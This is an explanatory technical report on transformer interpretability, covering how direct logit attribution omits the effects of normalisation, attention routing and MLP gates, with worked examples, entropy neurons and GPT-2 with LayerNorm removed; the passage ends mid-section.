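# What residual-stream attribution leaves out: attention routing, normalisation and internal gates in transformers

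## How a transformer's output is written as a sum

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

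Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, often start by asking which parts of a model pushed it toward a particular token. A first answer is easy to get in a transformer because each part adds its result to a running vector. The final vector is therefore a sum with one term per part, and so is each logit, with a complication about normalisation. Direct logit attribution (DLA) is the method of reading off each part's term in a logit. It needs only one run of the model, and the terms add up to the model's actual logit. But it holds several quantities fixed at their values from that run, even though the parts themselves help to set them.

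### The residual stream and what writes to it

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. It begins as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then adds two vectors to it, one from attention and one from an MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position up to $t$ and puts the results through a softmax. The resulting weights, which sum to one, are the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, and a matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

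$$a_t=\sum_{j\le t}A_{t,j}\,W_OW_V\,x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is what the head reads at position $j$, $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, $W_V$ makes the value and $W_O$ maps it back.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers passed to the second matrix are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each activation scales its neuron's fixed output vector, and the MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. "Component" here means anything whose output the model adds to the residual stream: an embedding, a head, an MLP or a single neuron.

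Heads and MLPs read the stream through a normalisation step that scales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, another normalisation step precedes the output matrix (the "unembedding"), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the additive view that most later work uses. They studied tiny models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum of separate head outputs. They also pointed out that the equation above separates into the pattern $A$, which determines which positions a head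 reads, and $W_OW_V$, which determines what it copies from them.

One can run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku later used the same method. The nonlinearity remains in the computation of $A$, which the second run skips.

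### The DLA formula

Take the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Write $e$ for the embedding, $a_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The last residual vector is

$$x=e+\sum_h a_h+\sum_\ell m_\ell=\sum_c c ,$$

where $c$ runs over all components. Nothing here is approximate.

Many current models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use a final normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides $x$ by its root mean square $\rho(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. If $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix for token $y$, and $w_y=\gamma\odot u_y$ is that row with the gain folded in, then

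$$\text{logit}_y=\frac{w_y\cdot x}{\rho(x)}=\sum_c\frac{w_y\cdot c}{\rho(x)} .$$

This is still an identity. The next step is where the freezing happens. Replace the function $\rho(x)$ by the number $\rho_0$ that it equalled in the observed run, and define

$$\text{DLA}_y(c)=\frac{w_y\cdot c}{\rho_0} .$$

The replacement doesn't change the sum of the terms for a single run. It matters when someone uses a term to work out what the logit would have been without $c$, because $\rho$ depends on every component in the sum, including $c$.

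GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector and adds a learned bias. As Elhage and colleagues explain, subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, so one can fold it into the weights, and the bias is a constant that belongs to no component. The division cannot be folded into the weights because the scale varies with the input.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) splits each head's contribution further, by the position it read from, as $A_{t,j}\,u_y\cdot W_OW_Vx_j$, leaving out the final normalisation. In its example, two heads both read "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt whose correct answer is "Yuki". One gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 and contributes almost nothing to the answer's logit, while the other gives it 0.08 and contributes 1.3. So an attention weight is a poor guide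 to a head's term, although the weight is a factor in that term and is taken as given.

### Why differences between logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities exactly as they were. A component that raised all logits by 5 would have a term of +5 for any single token and no influence on the prediction. Subtracting one logit from another removes such shifts. The difference also has a direct meaning:

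$$\text{logit}_y-\text{logit}_{y'}=\log\frac{p_y}{p_{y'}} .$$

With natural logarithms, logit differences are measured in nats, and a difference of 2 nats makes $y$ about seven times as probable as $y'$. DLA for a difference uses $w=w_y-w_{y'}$ in place of $w_y$. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) states explicitly that the weights on the two tokens sum to zero, so any offset they share cancels. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) instead centres the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. A drawback of using differences is that the attribution depends on the comparison token. When "Paris" is compared with "London", a component that promotes capital cities in general gets an attribution of roughly zero.

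Gao and Gao (2026) work through an example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Each prompt lists a dozen sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label one more. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct label led by 0.68 nats on average. Attention contributed +0.66 nats to this lead in layers 30–35 and +0.14 in layers 21–29, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The computed sums differed from the model's actual lead by 0.045 nats on average. The identity is exact, so this mismatch presumably comes from rounding, since they ran the model in 16-bit arithmetic.

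### A recent use of the totals

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used DLA to study why models output words they are instructed to avoid. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer and an added instruction not to use that word. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the word. Rana treated the final normalisation as a fixed linear map, as in the formula above, and summed contributions by layer and type. The table gives the averages at layer 27 for prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 0.8 before the instruction was added.

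| Outcome under the instruction | Prompts | Attention, layer 27 | MLP, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | 465 | −1.2 logits | +9.7 logits |
| Model used the word | 438 | −0.8 logits | +12.4 logits |

In failures, then, the last MLP pushed harder toward the word and the last attention layer pushed back less.

The attention figure is the vector that the layer's heads added at the answering position, projected onto the forbidden word's row of the output matrix. It doesn't account for why those heads attended where they did. If an earlier component redirected a head from the words "Do not" to some other part of the prompt, the effect is counted entirely in the head's term and not in the earlier component's. The figure also leaves out the attention output's effect on the MLP directly after it, which reads the stream with that output already added. Some of the 2.7-logit gap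 between the MLP figures could therefore have started in attention. The scale $\rho_0$ also differs from prompt to prompt, and a smaller scale enlarges every term. Each figure is a contribution to a single logit, so it would include any shift common to the whole vocabulary.

Rana's numbers still describe what each layer wrote to the residual stream, but testing whether attention caused the failures requires an intervention.

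### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures the change. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The choice can change the result. Gao and Gao kept the 67 heads of their proposed circuit and replaced the output of all the others at the answering position. When they used averages over ordinary text, the correct label lost its lead, but this also happened when they kept a random set of heads or none. The replacements had pushed the residual stream away from anything the late layers normally receive. When they instead used averages over prompts of the same kind with the same labels, they could distinguish their circuit from a random one.

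Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces a chosen activation with the corresponding one from a run on another input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect, so the patch tests how much of that difference the activation carries. Rana patched activations from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the answering position. Swapping the whole residual stream after layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in prompts where the model had obeyed. Swapping any single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10 on average. The model recomputed everything after the patch, so the second result includes attention's effect on the following MLP, which DLA omits. This suggests that no single layer's attention at that position was the main cause, but it doesn't show what several layers do together or what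 attention does at earlier positions.

Patching every component separately takes one run each. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once from a gradient. If $M$ is the output of interest and $\tilde c$ the replacement for $c$, the estimate is

$$M(\tilde c)-M(c)\approx(\tilde c-c)\cdot\nabla_cM .$$

The estimate needs only two forward runs and one backward pass to cover every component. It assumes that the output responds linearly all the way from $c$ to $\tilde c$, but attention often does not. Elhage and colleagues explain that when a head attends very confidently to one position, its softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key barely alters the attention pattern. The gradient is then close to zero, even if removing the key's content would make the head attend elsewhere.

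### Three effects with similar names

Let $M$ be the logit difference, and suppose the ablation sets $c$ to zero. One can compute the change in $M$ while letting more or less of the network respond to the ablation.

The **frozen-scale effect** is the effect of removing $c$ from the last residual vector while keeping the final scale at $\rho_0$. It equals $w\cdot c/\rho_0$, the same value as DLA.

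The **direct effect** also removes $c$ from the last residual vector only, but recomputes the final normalisation:

$$\text{DE}(c)=\frac{w\cdot x}{\rho(x)}-\frac{w\cdot(x-c)}{\rho(x-c)}=\frac{w\cdot c}{\rho_0}+w\cdot(x-c)\left(\frac1{\rho_0}-\frac1{\rho(x-c)}\right).$$

The last term, the correction that DLA lacks, is the total contribution of all the other components multiplied by the change in the inverse scale.

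The **total effect** removes $c$ where the model computes it and lets everything afterwards recompute, including attention patterns, MLPs and every normalisation.

A residual stream with two coordinates shows how much the frozen-scale and direct effects can differ. Let $x=(1,7)$, so that $\rho(x)=5$, and let $w=(1,0)$, so that $M=1/5=0.2$. Suppose one component wrote $c=(0,6)$. Its DLA is zero because it wrote nothing along $w$. Removing it changes the vector to $(1,1)$, which lowers the scale to 1 and raises $M$ to 1. The direct effect is $0.2-1=-0.8$, because the component reduced the output to a fifth of what it would have been. Suppose instead that the component wrote $(0.5,3.5)$, half of $x$. Its DLA is 0.1, half the total. Removing it halves both the vector and the scale, so $M$ stays at 0.2 and the direct effect is zero.

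The problem in the half-of-$x$ case also arises in practice. *READ* (2026) studies a video classifier built on a selective scan, a mechanism other than attention, whose output also passes through a normalisation. Projecting each token's contribution onto the classifier's row reproduced the logit exactly but still gave credit to tokens that only rescaled the stream. Between 32 and 44 percent of the projection direction lay along the stream itself, and a small change along the stream does not affect the logit.

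Papers use "direct effect" in both senses. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, computes "direct effects" with the scaling factor fixed, so they are frozen-scale effects in the terms above. *The Hydra Effect* defines the direct effect by intervention and treats the version with a constant normalisation as an approximation to it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, omits the normalisation, so the two senses coincide. He writes the logits as $W_U a+W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the output matrix, $a$ is a head's output and $R$ stands for all later computation, and labels the two terms direct and indirect. But $R(a)$ includes whatever the later layers would have written without the head, so the head's indirect effect is the change in $R$ when $a$ changes, not $R(a)$ itself.

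How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the attribution is used for. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its projections onto the output matrix by intervening on the direct path, and found the same pattern with different magnitudes. But the magnitudes can be quite inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the average error of direct logit attribution (DLA) for attention heads in GPT-2 Small is about half the size of the direct effect.

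### How a component can matter beyond its own term

A component can change the scale applied at the final normalisation, as in the two-coordinate example, and at the normalisation before every later head and MLP.

A head's output can change where later heads attend by altering their queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition and K-composition, and their best-known finding, the induction head, depends on K-composition. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, then at the next "Harry" the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the logit for that token. It can find that position because a head in the layer below has written there that the preceding token was "Harry", and the induction head's key uses this information. Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives the induction head a large term for "Potter" but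 gives no term to what the earlier head wrote, because that output is not in the residual stream of the position where the model makes the prediction. *The Hydra Effect* states the general rule that a unit at another token position can influence the output only through at least one attention head.

Finally, a component can change what later components compute from the content they receive. A later head may copy what it wrote (V-composition), or a later MLP may respond to it. Freezing attention makes the copying linear, so it can be traced, but the MLP is still nonlinear. Common activation functions have the form $z\cdot\sigma(z)$, a number times a gate that the number controls. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) removed this nonlinearity by also freezing the gate $\sigma(z)$ at its observed value. They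 tried this in a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that had learned the board game Othello. For 180 learned features of its MLP outputs, they compared the five most important inputs under the frozen gate with the five that direct patching picked out. The two lists agreed fairly well, with an average overlap of 0.68 (shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list), or roughly four out of five in common.

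A component can affect the output more through other routes than through its own term. In the Chinchilla study, total effects followed the frozen-scale ones "only somewhat" across the 45 components with the largest frozen-scale effects. The top two had much smaller total effects than their terms implied, while one head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly through other heads. Gao and Gao found a similar mixture in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They patched in the outputs of twenty heads from a prompt with the opposite answer, which moved the label difference by 1.08 nats. Holding the inputs to attention in layers 30–35 at their original values reduced the movement to 0.81, and also holding the inputs to those layers' MLPs reduced it to 0.39. So about a third of the effect reached the logits without passing through the last six layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same interventions did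 not reduce the effect, so the share that goes through later layers has to be measured for each model.

### An exact sum is not a causal claim

DLA's terms can add up to the model's real output even when the individual terms are wrong. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that applies the same split to models that score text, uses the match between the sum and the real output as its main correctness check. This check is good for finding bugs, but any set of vectors that adds up to $x$ would pass it. For example, subtracting an arbitrary vector from one component's term and adding it to another's would leave the total unchanged. *reward-lens* accordingly describes attribution as purely observational, and Gao and Gao say that their own decomposition is an accounting identity and does not test whether the circuit is faithful.

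*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) predicts that linear attribution will overstate the effect of removing a component, because other components compensate, so it pairs attribution with activation patching. Gao and Gao ran a small test of this kind. From the terms of the seven heads with the largest terms in the last layers, they predicted that ablating those heads would reduce the 0.68-nat lead by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24. They call this weak support, which seems fair.

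Gema and colleagues have stronger evidence that terms of similar size can mean different things. They ranked heads by how much of their contribution to the correct answer came from the relevant sentence in a long prompt rather than the surrounding text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. The heads at the bottom of the ranking had contributions just as large in absolute size, but disabling them did about as much damage as disabling random heads.

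## Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Suppose a model's last residual vector is the sum of two components' outputs, $a=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,4)$. The final normalisation is RMSNorm without a gain, and the logit of interest is the first coordinate of the normalised vector. The table shows how removing either component changes the logit.

| Removed | Vector left | Root mean square | Logit | Direct effect | DLA |
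|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.849 | | |
| $a$ | (0, 4) | 2.83 | 0 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| $b$ | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.414 | −0.566 | 0 |

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, $b$ has a DLA of zero although it lowers the logit through the scale.

The DLA terms add up to the logit, 0.849, while the direct effects add up to only 0.283. Removing both components takes the logit to zero, a joint effect of 0.849. The difference of 0.566 between the joint effect and the sum of the direct effects is an interaction term. It exists because $b$ acts only by rescaling what $a$ wrote, so removing $b$ changes nothing once $a$ is gone.

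Direct effects also depend on how finely one divides the vector. If two neurons had each written $(0,2)$ in place of $b$, removing either one would raise the logit by 0.328, but removing both would raise it by 0.566, less than the sum of 0.656. So the direct effects of an MLP's neurons need not add up to the direct effect of the MLP, even though their DLA terms add up to the MLP's DLA term.

The same problem appears for arbitrarily small changes. Shrinking a component $c$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the logit $M$ by about $-\varepsilon S(c)$, where

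$$S(c)=\text{DLA}(c)-M\,\frac{c\cdot x}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The second term comes from the scale. The fractions $c\cdot x/\|x\|^2$ sum to one over all components, so the sensitivities $S(c)$ sum to $M-M=0$, however one divides $x$. In the example, the sensitivities are 0.543 and −0.543. This is expected, because rescaling all of $x$ does not change the logit.

### Finding entropy neurons

Trained models contain neurons that behave much like $b$. Katz and Belinkov noticed them in GPT-2 in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues found them again and called them entropy neurons, because raising their activations had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), using models that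 are now old: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

They looked only at the last layer's MLP. Its output goes straight to the final normalisation, so no later head or MLP can respond to it. For each neuron they computed two numbers from the weights alone. One was the length of the neuron's output vector $v$. The other was the variance, over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, of the cosine between $v$ and the token's row $u_t$ of the output matrix:

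$$\text{LogitVar}(v)=\operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot v}{\|u_t\|\,\|v\|}\right).$$

If this variance is near zero, the neuron pushes all logits by roughly the same amount, which hardly affects the prediction. In GPT-2 Small, a few neurons had both a very low variance and a very long output vector. This is odd, because training penalises large weights. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must be useful in some way besides their direct contribution to the logits.

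### The scale live and frozen

To test whether the final normalisation was the missing route, they ablated one neuron at a time by setting its activation $n_i$ to its average $\bar n_i$. The last residual vector becomes

$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,v_i .$$

Write $\mathcal L(x,\rho)$ for the model's loss (the negative log probability of the true next token) when the last residual vector is $x$ and the normalisation divides by $\rho$. They measured

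$$\text{TE}_i=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(x,\rho(x))-\mathcal L(x^{-i},\rho(x^{-i}))\bigr|,$$

$$\text{DE}_i=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathcal L(x,\rho(x))-\mathcal L(x^{-i},\rho(x))\bigr| ,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over tokens of ordinary text. The first formula recomputes the scale after the ablation and the second keeps it frozen.

Stolfo and colleagues call these the total effect and the direct effect. Their "direct effect" is what this report calls a frozen-scale effect. Their "total effect" is both a direct effect and a total effect in this report's terms, since the two are the same for a last-layer neuron, which has only the normalisation after it. Both quantities also differ from DLA because they use the loss, which depends on every logit, and replace the neuron's activation with an average instead of zero.

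For GPT-2 Small they used 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and compared six entropy neurons with 100 neurons chosen at random. For the random neurons the two effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons TE was substantially larger than DE, and in some cases DE was only a small fraction of TE. To compare models they used the ratio

$$1-\frac{\text{DE}_i}{\text{TE}_i},$$

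which they describe as the fraction of a neuron's effect that the normalisation mediates. For entropy neurons it was about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. So the route through the scale isn't a quirk of one model, though in some families these neurons also have a sizeable frozen-scale effect.

DLA's error for these neurons is an extreme case of the error it makes for ordinary attention heads in GPT-2 Small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating these neurons has almost no effect in GPT-2 models whose normalisation is linear, where the scale can no longer respond to them.

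### Problems with the ratio

The ratio is not a true share, because it can fall outside the range from zero to one. Both effects are averages of absolute values, so the ratio does not show whether the neuron's writing to the logits and its change to the scale move the loss in the same direction. The table gives invented cases in which ablation changes the loss by the same amount on every token.

| Loss change, scale frozen | Loss change, scale live | $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$ |
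|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.10 | 0.8 |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| +0.30 | +0.10 | −2 |
| +0.00002 | +0.0001 | 0.8 |

In the second row the scale reverses the effect of the ablation, but the ratio is zero, as if the scale did nothing. In the third row the two routes partly cancel and the ratio falls far below zero. Stolfo and colleagues also found negative ratios in a different kind of neuron, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. They computed a similar ratio for these neurons, but held the logits' component along that frequency pattern constant instead of the scale. The ratio was clearly negative for some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, and they attribute this to two routes that counteract each other.

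The last row shows why the ratio can mislead when TE is small. A neuron that does almost nothing can have the same ratio as an important one, and when TE is close to zero, a small error in either measurement can change the ratio greatly. Readers therefore need to consider the ratio together with the size of the effect. In their plot for LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues show this size by colouring each neuron according to how much its ablation changes the entropy.

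Using absolute values makes sense because an entropy neuron raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so a plain average could be near zero for a neuron that matters on every token. The paper doesn't use the effect of the scale alone because a neuron that strongly boosts one particular token also lengthens the residual vector, and so could have a large effect through the scale without being an entropy neuron. The ratio works well for finding neurons whose frozen-scale effect is small relative to their total effect. It is less suitable for estimating how much DLA omits, and an 80 percent ratio does not mean that DLA misses 80 percent of a change in a logit.

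### The effective null space of the output matrix

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so it is surprising that a long vector in the stream could leave nearly all the logits unchanged relative to one another. To explain this, Stolfo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition of the output matrix, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so anything written in the last dozen directions lengthens the residual vector but hardly changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call this region an effective null space, because a true null space would have singular values of exactly zero.

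The six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the 12 directions where the unembedding matrix has its smallest singular values. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest fraction of their output in these directions also had the largest normalisation ratios. LLaMA2 7B has a similar group of neurons, which write to the bottom 40 of its 4,096 directions. Dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes parts of the network, may encourage such directions to form. In two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout on the residual stream, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

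If a component $c$ lies entirely in a null space, its DLA is zero for every logit difference. Removing it multiplies every difference by the same number:

$$M(x-c)=s\,M(x),\qquad s=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(x-c)} .$$

An entropy neuron that lengthens the vector has $s>1$, so removing it multiplies every gap between logits by $s$ and leaves ties unchanged. With $s=1.5$, a gap of 2 nats becomes 3, and in a choice between two tokens the probability of the more likely token rises from 88 to 95 percent. The neuron's direct effect on a logit difference is therefore proportional to that difference, so the neuron's output alone is not enough to calculate it.

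*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by a positive number, never changes a classifier's accuracy, because the highest logit stays the highest. This is why entropy neurons change confidence but rarely change the top token. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2 7B by ablating last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens. The neurons that depended on the normalisation had large effects on entropy but little effect on which token came first. The top token can still change for two reasons. The effective null space is only approximately null, so some of the neuron's output reaches the logits. LayerNorm also adds its bias after the division, so in GPT-2 rescaling changes the size of the bias relative to everything else.

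### An entropy neuron during repeated text

The strongest case in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer. On ordinary text, its activity slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents much larger losses where the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

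Induction heads make language models very confident on repeated text. To see what entropy neurons do there, the authors built 200-token inputs by repeating 100 tokens of web text. Average loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second half, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The authors then capped one neuron at a time in the second half at its average activation from the first. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the output entropy by up to 70 percent, so its increased activation had been making the model much less confident. In 1,000 natural passages that contained a repeated run of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20 percent, which is probably closer to the neuron's effect in normal use.

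DLA would miss almost all of this. It would show induction heads promoting the next token of the repeated text, but it would give a term close to zero for the neuron that holds the model's confidence down.

The neuron's own input raises a similar problem. To find out what activates the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues disabled GPT-2 Small's three leading induction heads by forcing them to attend to the first token. Disabling only head 1 in layer 5 reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to roughly 4. Disabling the other two as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. When they instead replaced head 1's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8, so the neuron responds mainly to a general sign of repetition and much less to the particular token.

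They also split the neuron's input into a sum with one term per earlier component, each term being the dot product of that component's output with the neuron's input weights. This is DLA applied to a neuron instead of a logit. For neuron 2378 and four of the other five, the induction heads' terms were not especially large. The terms were often negative, even for neurons whose activation fell when the heads were off, so a reader relying on the sum would wrongly conclude that the heads suppress those neurons. They suggest that the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in layer 11 pass on the heads' signal with its sign reversed.

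### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found candidate entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B, making up 0.7 to 2 of every thousand neurons in the last layer. But in Llama-3-8B these neurons had shorter output vectors than the layer's other neurons. A search that starts from unusually long vectors would miss them, so they selected neurons by low LogitVar and a large fraction of output in the null space. The size of that space is partly a matter of choice. They counted 40 directions in GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12.

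They tested whether these neurons discourage copying, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the text contradicts what the model learned in training. They set the entropy neurons to their average activations and recorded whether the answer switched between the copied one (Italy), the remembered one (France) and something else. Between 0.1 and 1 percent of answers switched, depending on the model, which is a small effect but larger than for most of 100 random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent of the answers that had been neither copied nor remembered became copied ones, against 0.2 percent for random sets. Only 0.5 percent of remembered answers became copied ones, against 0.9 percent for random sets. These results support some role in holding back copying, but give little support for a general preference for memory over context.

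The scale probably doesn't cause these switches. The models always produced the token with the highest logit, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm without a bias, so dividing by a different scale cannot change which token that is. In those two models, apart from rounding, every switch must come from what the neurons added to the logits. That contribution can become large. When Tighidet and colleagues set Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to unusually high activations, 99.5 percent of the answers switched category. A neuron with a low LogitVar can therefore still reorder the leading tokens if its activation is high enough.

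In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested ten base models: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. In each, Xu took the 5 percent of unembedding directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the last residual vector's content there with its average over other documents. Xu froze the final normalisation scale so that the replacement could not affect the output through it. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length within randomly chosen subspaces.

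The changes in the bottom directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the prediction several times as much. They replaced the top token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, depending on the model, against 10 to 29 percent for the random changes. This is because a measure of logit movement weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the prediction depends on the few plausible ones. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, the choice may be between "cup" and "glass", whose rows in the output matrix can differ along a direction in which most of the vocabulary hardly varies. Xu found that the bottom directions held several times their proportional share of the difference between the two leading tokens.

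LogitVar has the same weakness, since it also weights every token equally. DLA for the difference between "cup" and "glass" avoids this weakness and would include this contribution exactly. A component that writes into the bottom directions may therefore have a substantial DLA for the pair of tokens that matters, and one has to compute that DLA before concluding that the component acts only through the scale.

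When Xu let the scale respond, the change in the prediction relative to random changes was between 1.00 and 1.21 times its frozen-scale value, across various kinds of text and positions. The two experiments removed different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 80 percent that Stolfo and colleagues found. Xu replaced everything in the bottom 5 percent of directions, whichever components had written it, while Stolfo and colleagues ablated single neurons that write mostly into the bottom 1 or 2 percent. Most of the singular values in Xu's band are also small but not close to zero. Only two directions in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B have singular values close to zero, but they carried 43 and 38 percent of the squared length of the change. Content in these directions can alter the scale while barely affecting the logits directly, so they are the most likely place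 to find neurons like $b$ in the Qwen models. However, Xu did not ablate individual neurons.

It is also unclear how much entropy neurons contribute to the differences in confidence between a base model and the chat model made from it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base and chat models in families including Llama-3.1-8B. It identified entropy neurons as the ten with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. These were largely the same neurons before and after the additional training, with very similar weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the comparison covers the neurons' output weights but not how strongly they activate, which the additional training could change through earlier layers. Selecting for long vectors may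 also have excluded relevant neurons, if Llama-3.1-8B resembles Llama-3-8B.

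## GPT-2 with its normalisation made linear

DLA and the direct effect differ because the final normalisation divides by a number that changes when a component is removed. In a model that always divided by the same number, they would be equal. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) turned GPT-2 Small into such a model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and measured how far DLA is from the direct effect in the original GPT-2 Small.

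### Replacing the scale by a constant

LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its coordinates, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$. The replacement changes only the division:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta .$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over many tokens at the time of replacement, and it stays fixed afterwards. The normalisation is then a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

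This is a harsher change than the freezing in DLA, which keeps each token's own scale. FakeLN gives every token the same scale, which alters the output almost everywhere. When Heimersheim replaced all of GPT-2 Small's normalisations at once, the loss overflowed or stayed far above 20 nats, and further training did not repair the model. (Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8.)

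Both projects therefore replaced one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. Baroni and colleagues went through the layers from first to last three times, replacing the normalisations before the MLPs, then those for the queries and keys, then those for the values. They replaced the final normalisation last. GPT-2 normalises the input to queries, keys and values in a single step, but Heimersheim had found that the values were more sensitive to a fixed scale, so both projects treated the values separately. In GPT-2 Small, the replacements ran from step 20 to step 104 of 300, with about half a million tokens in each step. In some trial runs, Baroni and colleagues could replace the MLP or query-and-key normalisations in all layers together, but they always had to pause between replacements for the values. This suggests that where GPT-2's heads attend depends less on the varying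 scale than what they copy does.

The first token of a text caused trouble because its vector is much longer than the others. Heimersheim gave it a separate constant and withdrew that constant near the end. When Baroni and colleagues tried this, withdrawing the constant nearly always ruined the run. They instead added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\bigr].$$

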